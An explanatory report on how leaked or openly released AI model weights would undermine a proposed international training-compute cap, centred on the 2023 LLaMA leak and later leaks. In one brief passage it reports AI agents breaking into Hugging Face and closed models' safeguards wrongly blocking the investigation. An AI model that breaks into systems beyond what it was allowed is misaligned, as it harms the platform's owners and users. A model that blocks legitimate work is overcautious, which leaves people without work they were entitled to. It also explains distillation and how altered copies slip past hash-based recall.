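# Leaked and Openly Released AI Model Weights as an Irreversible Breach of International Limits

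## Model weights, international limits and the ways weights become public

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how an AI model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. An international limit on AI is an agreement between states to cap or forbid some kind of AI development, such as training with more than a set amount of computation. Under such a limit, states could inspect data centres and count chips. But once a model's weights are public, no government can collect every copy, and a country that never broke the limit may end up running a model that exceeds it. No binding international limit on advanced AI existed at the end of November 2026, so the question of how a limit would deal with public weights still applies only to proposals.

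### Expensive to train, cheap to copy

A language model turns text into numbers, then does a long series of multiplications and additions on them to produce the next piece of text. The weights are mostly the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts with random weights and automatically adjusts them, using an enormous quantity of text, to improve the model's predictions. Modern systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

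The usual measure of a training run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4×10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, sustains perhaps 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, so it would need about 10¹⁰ seconds, or a little over 300 years, to do that many. A thousand chips would need just under four months. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a thousand would cost roughly $31 million, not counting the building, electricity, staff or failed experiments.

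A model with 700 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 700 gigabytes, which can be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about an hour and a half. Running the copy takes a server or two with high-end chips, which is more than most households own but a tiny fraction of the hardware needed to train the model.

Most people who use Claude or ChatGPT never have access to the weights. They send text over the internet to the company's computers, which run the model and send back an answer. These are closed models, so the company can monitor use, refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic, the maker of Claude, found users working in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned and reported the accounts.

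The developer of an open-weight model puts its weights online for anyone to download. Users run the model on their own hardware, and the developer may never learn what they use it for. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that a model is like a helper, and that some companies control your dealings with the helper while others let you take the helper home. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that users' freedom to run these models as they like covers attacks as well as ordinary work. Open-weight models can also be used for work that closed models block. When agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified Hugging Face's own investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

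An "open-weight" release includes less than an "open source" one. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model. This omission hardly matters for an international limit, because the weights contain the result of the expensive training run and are enough to use the model or train it further. Licence terms offer limited restraint. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

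### Release, leak, theft and distillation

A *release* is deliberate publication of the weights by the developer, as when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in 2026. Everyone gains access to the model, including the developer's competitors and its government's adversaries. A developer can also withhold the weights. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world, unveiled its latest flagship Qwen without them, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

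In a *leak*, somebody publishes the weights without the developer's consent, as happened in March 2023 to LLaMA, a model that Meta had meant only for approved researchers. Anyone can then download the same file they would get from a release, so the developer's consent affects only who is to blame.

*Theft* means that one actor secretly takes the weights and keeps them to itself. For example, an intelligence service might break into a company's servers, copy the file and run the model in its own data centre. The company may not know, because its original file is still in place. A theft becomes a leak if the thief, or someone who steals from the thief, puts the file online.

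*Distillation* copies a model's abilities without copying its weights. The distiller sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains a second model on them. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US security agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation gives one actor a partial copy, because the second model learns only what the collected answers reveal. The distiller also needs chips and a training run of its own, so a cap on training computation would still restrict distillation somewhat, though it would not restrict a person who downloads finished weights.

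The better the public models are, the more an outsider gains from downloading one. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. They judge that DeepSeek has since narrowed the gap, while Meta's Llama 4 disappointed. Moonshot says its own Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though it claims wins in some categories, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch. Even on a cautious reading of this evidence, some openly released models are close enough to the frontier that a limit set a little below it would cover them.

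### What limits exist

The declaration from the February 2025 Paris summit is the nearest thing to a worldwide position on AI. It had 64 signatories, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The declaration endorsed open-source AI for the public, and Özcan and colleagues criticize it for not dealing separately with the most advanced models. They also found no common international standard for when a developer may publish weights. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it is the law of one bloc and sets no ceiling on training.

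AI companies' voluntary commitments became more serious in the autumn of 2026, but no foreign government can enforce them. On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, under which developers would have to show adequate safeguards before building anything stronger. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. OpenAI also said that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that this had hurt its competitive position. Anthropic has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for legislation requiring independent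 testing.

The US government also has a voluntary framework for testing the cyber abilities of advanced models, finalised in August 2026. Officials told developers that it would not cover open-weight models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta AI model hacks company during cybersecurity test* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. The government therefore did not plan to test these models before publication, although it cannot recall them afterwards.

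The United States and China are holding talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the next round of talks, called that the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews, in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), prints both governments' wording. The two texts nearly match, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology, where the Chinese one uses "AI". According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Scott Bessent described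 the aims in November as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing, keeping human judgment in control and warning each other of serious incidents, and did not list a cap of any kind.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. The same article reports that Trump declared the United States' opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", which is a clear obstacle to a binding limit.

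Binding caps have only been proposed. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) calls on governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without waiting for another warning. Scher and colleagues make a much more detailed proposal, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. To check compliance, the coalition would locate the world's AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to gather more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s outside a monitored site. At the rate assumed earlier, sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit and a thousand would take about a month, so a significant hidden run would need a large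 number of chips.

The draft concedes that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. It also gives figures for two models that were already public when it appeared: DeepSeek-R1, at about four times the proposed ceiling, and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at about five times. Even if states had signed the agreement the day after the draft came out, models above its ceiling would already have been on private computers around the world.

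### Why a leak differs from other breaches

Suppose states have adopted the 10²⁴ ceiling and inspectors catch a company training a model above it. The run takes weeks, draws power throughout and takes place in a building that can be located. The authorities can order the company to stop, cut off the electricity, remove the chips and delete the half-trained model. The company's staff keep what they have learned, but the other parties are otherwise in roughly the same position as before the run.

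If the company finishes its run and someone posts the weights, people download the file within hours and post it elsewhere, so taking down the first copy leaves the others online. The government concerned can prosecute the leaker, fine the company and close the data centre, but every downloaded file still works. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button". Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control on publication, but thinks export controls can still do some good afterwards if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Theft is less final than a leak, because a thief who wants an advantage has reason to guard the file. A government could bargain for its deletion, though it could never be certain that the last copy was gone.

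A compute threshold also does not restrict people who download a leaked model. The threshold is measured in training operations, and downloading a finished model involves none, so chip inspectors would have no illegal training run to find.

Time makes this worse under a limit than without one. In the present race a leaked model falls behind within months, because developers keep producing better ones. If a limit held, lawful models would improve slowly or not at all, and a leaked model from above the ceiling could stay ahead of them for years. The more successful the limit is in every other respect, the more one leak is worth to whoever wants to get around it. (A leak of some small model from well below the ceiling would do the agreement no harm.)

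States that want a limit therefore have to decide whether publishing weights is itself a violation or only training the model is. They do not yet agree. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the approach to open-source models among the issues the US-China talks still need to address.

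They also have to settle who is responsible. A private company trains the model, the leaker may be an employee or a foreign hacker, and the servers may be in a third country. It is far from clear that any one government should be held responsible for all of this.

They also have to consider how rivals will judge the state the weights came from. Other governments would see the same file online whether that state had arranged the leak, tolerated it or tried hard to prevent it. Washington and Beijing might use their new incident channel to explain a leak, but Berkowitz (2026) observes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

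## The LLaMA leak of 2023 and why it could not be undone

In March 2023 LLaMA became the first proprietary AI model from a major technology firm to leak to the public, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta, which owns Facebook, had announced the model a week earlier. Meta reacted quickly, within hours in one case, and websites removed some copies at its request, but this made very little difference. In June two US senators still described the model as available to anyone, anywhere in the world.

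### One week from announcement to leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). The model came in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, usually called "parameters" and written as 7B, 13B and so on. Meta argued that most researchers could not study large models because they lacked the computers to train and run them, and that this slowed work on problems such as bias and misinformation. So it offered the weights under a noncommercial licence. Academics, people in government or civil society, and industrial laboratories could apply, and Meta would decide case by case.

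Meta gave approved applicants copies of LLaMA's weights. It could have kept the model closed, as OpenAI did with its models, but then researchers could not have examined or changed the weights. Once researchers had the files, only the licence and their own good faith kept them from sharing them.

On Friday 3 March somebody posted a torrent of LLaMA on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A torrent lets people download a file from each other instead of from a central server. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that the link spread quickly, and that someone submitted a request on Meta's page on GitHub, a site for publishing code, asking the company to add the link there.

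Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, described how he downloaded LLaMA in an interview whose transcript he put online. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours. While he waited, he looked through the parts that had already arrived and found a working download link that Meta had sent to an approved applicant. The leaker had apparently included it by accident. Presser used it to download LLaMA straight from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second, so he could start experimenting within about half an hour. He told everyone about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours.

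At about two in the morning, while at a party, Presser spent 90 minutes copying everything to a Cloudflare storage service that charges nothing for outgoing data and changing his download script to fetch the files from there. An ordinary provider could have charged thousands of dollars in data fees for a popular file of this size. By the interview on 6 March, his announcement had more than 140,000 views, and he assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the model.

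The leaked files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared them with the version Meta distributed and told The Verge that they matched (*Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*). Meta would not tell The Verge whether the files were authentic or where they came from, but acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reports that Meta also said it would not give up its open research practices.

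Presser thought Meta could identify the leaker, because it had probably generated a separate link for each applicant and the leaker's link was in the torrent. Even if it could, Meta had no way to learn who had the files.

### The takedown requests

By the week of 6 March, users had put copies on Hugging Face, and Meta was asking for their removal. In *Legal issue(s)*, a notice posted on one of the copies, the Hugging Face staff member osanseviero wrote that Meta had called the upload an unauthorized distribution of its property and that Hugging Face was investigating. osanseviero asked both the uploader and Meta for an explanation, in public if possible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, cautioned users against uploading the weights. The flagged copy was offline by the time Vice reported on it.

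Two weeks later, on 20 March, a contractor acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice against llama-dl, a repository belonging to Presser (Meta, 2023). Other users had copied the repository, and after reviewing a sample of the copies, the contractor believed that all or most of them infringed Meta's rights as much as the original did. GitHub therefore applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

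Deleting 403 copies at once shows how well a takedown can work when the host cooperates and has a list of the copies. But llama-dl apparently contained Presser's download script, about a page of text, and not the weights. People who had already run the script kept what they had downloaded, and anyone could write another.

Meta's legal position was also weaker than its tone suggested. Most people who downloaded LLaMA had never agreed to its licence, so the company relied on copyright instead. Whether copyright covers model weights is open to dispute, because a computer sets them automatically.

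### Laptops, a phone and Alpaca

Many early users of the leaked model thought it was bad. Presser traced the problem to the default settings in Meta's code, which let the model repeat itself endlessly. He changed a few of them, published the result, and judged LLaMA to be close to GPT-3, the OpenAI model family behind ChatGPT. The fix required a little specialist knowledge, and Presser made it available to everyone within a few days.

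Hardware looked like a more serious obstacle. Stella Biderman, who directed the research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own a machine that could run the largest version. Users soon got around this. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that one user ran the 65-billion-parameter version on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour, and that the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook Pro. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* recorded at the time that by 14 March, eleven days after the leak, LLaMA was producing about one token (a word or piece of a word) per second on an old Pixel 5 phone. Much of this depended on quantisation, which shrinks the file by storing each weight less precisely.

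LLaMA could continue a text but did not reliably follow instructions. On 6 March, Presser predicted that someone would turn it into a personal ChatGPT within two years. A Stanford team announced something close to that a week later.

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started with 175 hand-written examples of instructions with good responses. They used distillation to get more data, having OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write examples in the same style until they had 52,000, which cost less than $500. Then they post-trained the smallest LLaMA on these examples for three hours on eight A100s, for less than $100. Post-training is further training of a model that has already been through its main, expensive run.

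The five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The test was small and the developers were the judges. Taori and colleagues acknowledge its limits, and also that Alpaca makes things up more often than OpenAI's model. But the amount of computing involved is not in doubt. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token. Meta trained the 7-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens, which took about 4×10²² operations, or more than three years on one H100 at the rate assumed earlier. Alpaca's extra training took the equivalent of one A100 running for a day.

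The Stanford team was careful. They limited Alpaca to academic use because Meta's licence forbade commercial use and OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to build competing models. They asked Meta for guidance before publishing Alpaca's weights. They shut down their public demonstration on 21 March, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters, but the code stayed online, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023).

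None of this restrained anyone else. Taori and colleagues had published the data and the recipe, and the leak had supplied the weights, so anyone with the 7-billion-parameter model could make their own Alpaca for about $100. They recognised that anyone who did this would avoid the content filter and watermark in their demonstration. *Runaway LLaMA* points out the irony that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers waited for Meta's permission.

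Nothing suggests that the Stanford team behind Alpaca used leaked files, and an approved researcher could have done the same work without the leak. A 4chan user built BasedGPT, a chatbot based on LLaMA that people prompted to produce hate speech, but he said he had downloaded the model legitimately. The leak mainly increased the number of people who could do these things without asking for access.

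### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading Democrat and Republican on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks. They argued that Meta had released LLaMA with so little protection that it should have known the model would spread, and that it appeared to have done no meaningful assessment of that risk. They accepted that open models help research and competition, but objected that criminals would always have LLaMA, whereas a company can update a centralised model when people abuse it. As an example, they said that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which someone poses as a person's son and asks for money, while LLaMA wrote it.

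The senators asked Meta to answer by 15 June. They wanted to know how many researchers it had approved, what safeguards it had used, what it had done to track the model since, and whether it had considered giving researchers access without giving them the files. The number of researchers matters because a developer can trust every recipient almost completely and still expect to lose control of the files. Suppose, as an illustration, that Meta approved 1,000 people and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak would then be about 63 per cent.

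Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter, but told a company meeting that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach", according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak*. Several experts who spoke to VentureBeat agreed with him. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, said that LLaMA was less capable than the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that its release was not an unacceptable risk. He preferred to regulate how people use such models rather than who may have them.

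Manning also doubted that LLaMA had much effect on how fast language models spread, because the Technology Innovation Institute, backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), had since published a better one called Falcon. William Falcon, an American software executive with no evident connection to the model, asked what the US government was supposed to do about it: "Tell the UAE they can’t make the model public?" In 2023 the US government had no agreement under which it could ask for that. This is a gap in the senators' case, since they were pressing one American company about a kind of model that other countries could build and publish.

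Meta responded most fully in July, when it released Llama 2. This time Meta (2023) published the weights free for research and commercial use, including versions trained for conversation. Microsoft and Amazon offered the model through their cloud services, and Hugging Face, which had been handling Meta's takedown requests four months earlier, hosted it. Meta argued that openness was safer because thousands of outsiders would find problems and help fix them. It had tested the conversational versions for safety and attached a policy forbidding certain uses.

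When Meta released Llama 2, it mentioned the demand for the first LLaMA, which had drawn more than 100,000 requests for access, but did not say that the leak had changed its mind. Llama 2 drew more than 150,000 download requests in its first week, according to Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023). Whatever the reason for it, the release removed most of Meta's motive for tracking down old copies of LLaMA.

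### Why recall failed

The files were easy to move. Each weight of the original LLaMA takes up two bytes, so the 65-billion version fills 130 gigabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second carries 125 megabytes a second and delivers the whole thing in about 17 minutes. The same calculation works for other sizes, including a much larger modern model that someone has quantised to four bits, or half a byte, per weight:

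| Model | Storage per weight | File size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 4 bits | 3.5 GB | 28 seconds | 5 minutes |
| LLaMA, 65 billion weights | 2 bytes | 130 GB | 17 minutes | 3 hours |
| All four LLaMA sizes | 2 bytes | 236 GB | 31 minutes | 5 hours |
| A model with a trillion weights | 4 bits | 500 GB | 67 minutes | 11 hours |

These times are for one person downloading one copy. A torrent adds sources as people download, because the software cuts the file into pieces and everyone who has received a piece sends it on to others. The original uploader can disconnect once the others hold a full set between them. If each holder of the 65-billion model passed on one complete copy every 17 minutes, one copy would become 1,024 in just under three hours. Real torrents are less orderly (Presser's was expected to take most of a day),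 but Meta took more than two weeks to send its notice to GitHub.

Meta could disable its own download link because it ran the server. It could not shut down the torrent, and it had to ask others to remove the other copies. GitHub, Hugging Face and Cloudflare each have their own procedures and act only on what their own customers have stored. All three operate in the United States and have good reason to comply with an American copyright notice. A host in another country may be subject to different law or may not answer.

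A takedown can also push people towards hosts that are harder to reach. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, an undated summary of a forum post and not a strong source, describes a later case in which a free-software project removed all its modified Llama models after a legal notice sent on Meta's behalf. The project then set up a mirror of its software in Germany and planned more, to avoid depending on any single provider. If the summary is accurate, the notice got the models removed but made any future action against the project harder.

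A person who downloaded LLaMA to a home computer and then disconnected the torrent software left nothing online to take down, and no register of these people exists. A court could order a particular person to delete the file, but it would first have to identify that person and then trust that they had deleted it.

Altered copies cause a different problem. A website can automatically block a known file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's exact contents. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and both quantisation and post-training of the kind that produced Alpaca change nearly all the weights. The altered model's capabilities are still recognisably LLaMA's, and an expert who compared the weights might well establish where it came from, but a search for the original file will not find it. A government that wanted to recall a model would have to decide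 how much alteration makes it a new one, and then search for copies whose hashes it does not know.

When many people hold copies of a model, a complete recall is unlikely to succeed even if each copy is very likely to be deleted. Suppose 1,000 people hold copies independently, and the authorities have a 99 per cent chance of getting any one of them deleted. The chance of getting all of them deleted is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000, and on average ten copies would survive. To have even a 50 per cent chance of deleting them all, the authorities would need a chance of more than 99.9 per cent for each copy. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody knows how many copies of LLaMA exist or the odds of deleting one.

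The calculation wrongly assumes that each copy's deletion is independent of the others. GitHub removed 403 repositories with one decision, and such mass removals make recall easier than the calculation suggests. They don't help with the copies that matter most, which are on private disks. If the authorities were certain to delete the 990 of 1,000 copies on cooperative platforms, and had an even chance of deleting each of the ten on private disks, the chance of a complete recall would be about one in a thousand. It would be zero if even one holder, such as a foreign intelligence service, were out of reach.

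An incomplete recall might still reduce spam and casual misuse, because fewer people will use a model if they have to search for it. But an international limit exists largely to restrain capable organisations, and these are the most likely to have kept a copy.

### A licence breach, not a treaty breach

LLaMA is an imperfect precedent for a leak under an international limit. The leaker broke Meta's terms for sharing the model, but no state had promised another that such a model would not exist. By the rule of thumb used for Alpaca, training the largest LLaMA took about 5.5×10²³ operations, roughly half the 10²⁴ limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Their draft would have allowed the training run, subject to approval and monitoring.

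LLaMA was also not the most capable model of its day, though CyberScoop called it the most powerful one that the public could download. In tests it matched or beat GPT-3 and some larger models from Google. But in the same month as the leak, OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying customers, a better option for anyone who wanted the most capable AI available. GPT-4 still led on most benchmarks the following January.

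There was also little evidence of harm. The Verge reports that the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", while the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied that there seemed to be no documented cases of malicious use of language models. By June the senators could point to people using LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations there, but their examples of fraud and cybercrime were mostly hypothetical.

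Arguably, nobody tried very hard to recall LLaMA. Meta sent copyright notices, but governments that saw a leaked model as a threat to their security could seize servers, criminalize possession and put pressure on foreign hosts. They might remove far more copies from the public internet than Meta did. The main reasons to think they would still fail are the private copies and the arithmetic above, more than Meta's experience. A more dangerous model would probably prompt a more determined recall effort, but people would probably also try harder to hide it.

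### Miqu and later leaks

A second well-documented leak involved the French company Mistral. On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" put a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and an anonymous user posted the link on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that the model used Mistral's prompt format and came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked it on purpose, since the company was known for publishing models without announcement.

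Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, explained that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked the model. It was an old model that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2, and the leaked copy was quantised and watermarked. The watermark did not stop the copying. Someone soon published an "unquantised" version, converted back to a more precise format, so a changed file was circulating while people were still arguing about where the first one came from.

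Mistral seems not to have attempted a recall. Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and the company apparently had no plans to get the model removed, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. This was a reasonable commercial decision, since Mistral had moved on to better models and the publicity was flattering. Under an international limit, though, other states might care a great deal about such a leak, even if the developer found it funny. They would also have to sort out a tangled history in which an American company had published the original weights, a French one had retrained them, and a customer's employee had put the result online.

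Two leaks at Anthropic in 2026 attracted a lot of attention, but neither involved weights. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that in March a misconfigured publishing system exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, some of them about an unreleased model. Anthropic also accidentally published about 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. Halligan's *AI wobbles, leaks*, a blog post that relays press and social media accounts, says Anthropic withdrew the package and sent takedown notices while other people set up mirrors. One developer also published what he presented as a fresh rewrite in another programming language, which would be much harder to remove on copyright grounds than a copy.

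## What released weights let others do under a limit

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cap new training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, but anyone who had already downloaded a model trained with more compute than that could keep it and improve it. How much this weakens the cap depends on the rules for further training and on how good the public models already are.

### Starting from finished weights

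The draft counts any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, and sets a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for it. For DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP, the arithmetic is short:

10²³ ÷ (4×10²⁴) = 0.025

A holder of R1's weights could therefore add 2.5 per cent to the computation DeepSeek had already used, producing a model trained with 4.1×10²⁴ FLOP, which nobody could lawfully train from scratch. The holder could add up to 10²² FLOP, or 0.25 per cent, without approval. Post-training beyond that, like any other run of that size, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

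Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored site, would take about 18 days to do 10²² operations at the rate assumed earlier, and about six months to do 10²³. (Scher and colleagues give about a week for the smaller run, which assumes the chips work close to their rated maximum.) So a holder willing to skip the approval could do all the post-training the draft allows on about $500,000 of hardware that no inspector visits. Training R1 itself on the same chips would take about 20 years.

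If the draft had only its main ceiling, the same person could put another 10²⁴ FLOP into R1, a quarter of the compute originally used to train it. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above the ceiling by mid-2025, and they expect many of these to be public by the time an agreement starts. They accept that states cannot stop people from using those models, but think states can stop large modifications because these need many chips.

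Post-training can change a model a great deal. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced its successor, GLM-5.3, in August. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's statement that both use the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". The newer model later ranked first among open-weight models in a ranking of cyber abilities. The draft's cap would have prevented this post-training only if it took more than 10²³ FLOP. If it took less, the cap is too loose to prevent gains like these.

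R1 is also no longer the best starting point. The table uses training estimates from Epoch AI and gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one number.

| Open-weight model | Published | Training FLOP | 10²³ FLOP as a share | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0×10²⁴ | 2.5% | 142 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated version | July 2025 | 4.8×10²⁴ | 2.1% | 146 |
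| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9×10²⁴ | 2.0% | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2×10²⁴ | 2.4% | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8×10²⁴ | 1.7% | 148 |

All five models exceed the draft's ceiling, though a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would have allowed them all. Training computation is also a poor guide to ability when comparing models from different years. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 took about 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP to train, several times more than any model in the table, but scored only 126.

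Better methods could also weaken the post-training cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. Assuming post-training improves at that rate, in a little over two years 10²³ FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. The draft tries to prevent this by restricting research into training methods. Because the cap applies to a post-training run, its enforcers would also have to decide whether a second run on the same weights starts a new count.

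### How close public models are to the frontier

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by how long ago a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. Using its index, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, *Open-weight models*, includes an earlier estimate and a separate one for cyber abilities.

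Two government bodies run their own tests. One of them, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On long simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives less weight to the second result because it had few simulations and could not tell whether the model stalled because it lacked cyber skill or because it could not keep working through long tasks.

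*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), puts the model's overall ability near that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro less favorably, placing it eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

| Assessor | Date | Open-weight model | Abilities tested | Lag |
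|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Average of leading models | General | 3 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Average since January | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

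These figures show no clear trend. AISI thinks the cyber gap has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured for most of 2025, but Epoch's later cyber figure is at the long end of AISI's new range. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in cyber ability that the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and many older tests are now too easy to separate good models from better ones. CAISI scored both GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 91 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42, Opus 4.8 61 and Mythos Preview 80. Z.ai had claimed that its model's coding ability fell between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus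 4.8.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests might overstate the gap because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions. Doubling Epoch's four months gives eight, which matches CAISI's figure for DeepSeek. A gap of four to eight months seems a fair estimate, though the cyber numbers deserve more confidence than the general ones.

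Newer releases have not changed this much. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. American developers had been much further back until October, when Meta published Muse Spark Open and the start-up Reflection announced its first model, Beam. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western one, excluding those two. A rule on releases that China did not accept would therefore not cover most of the strongest open-weight models.

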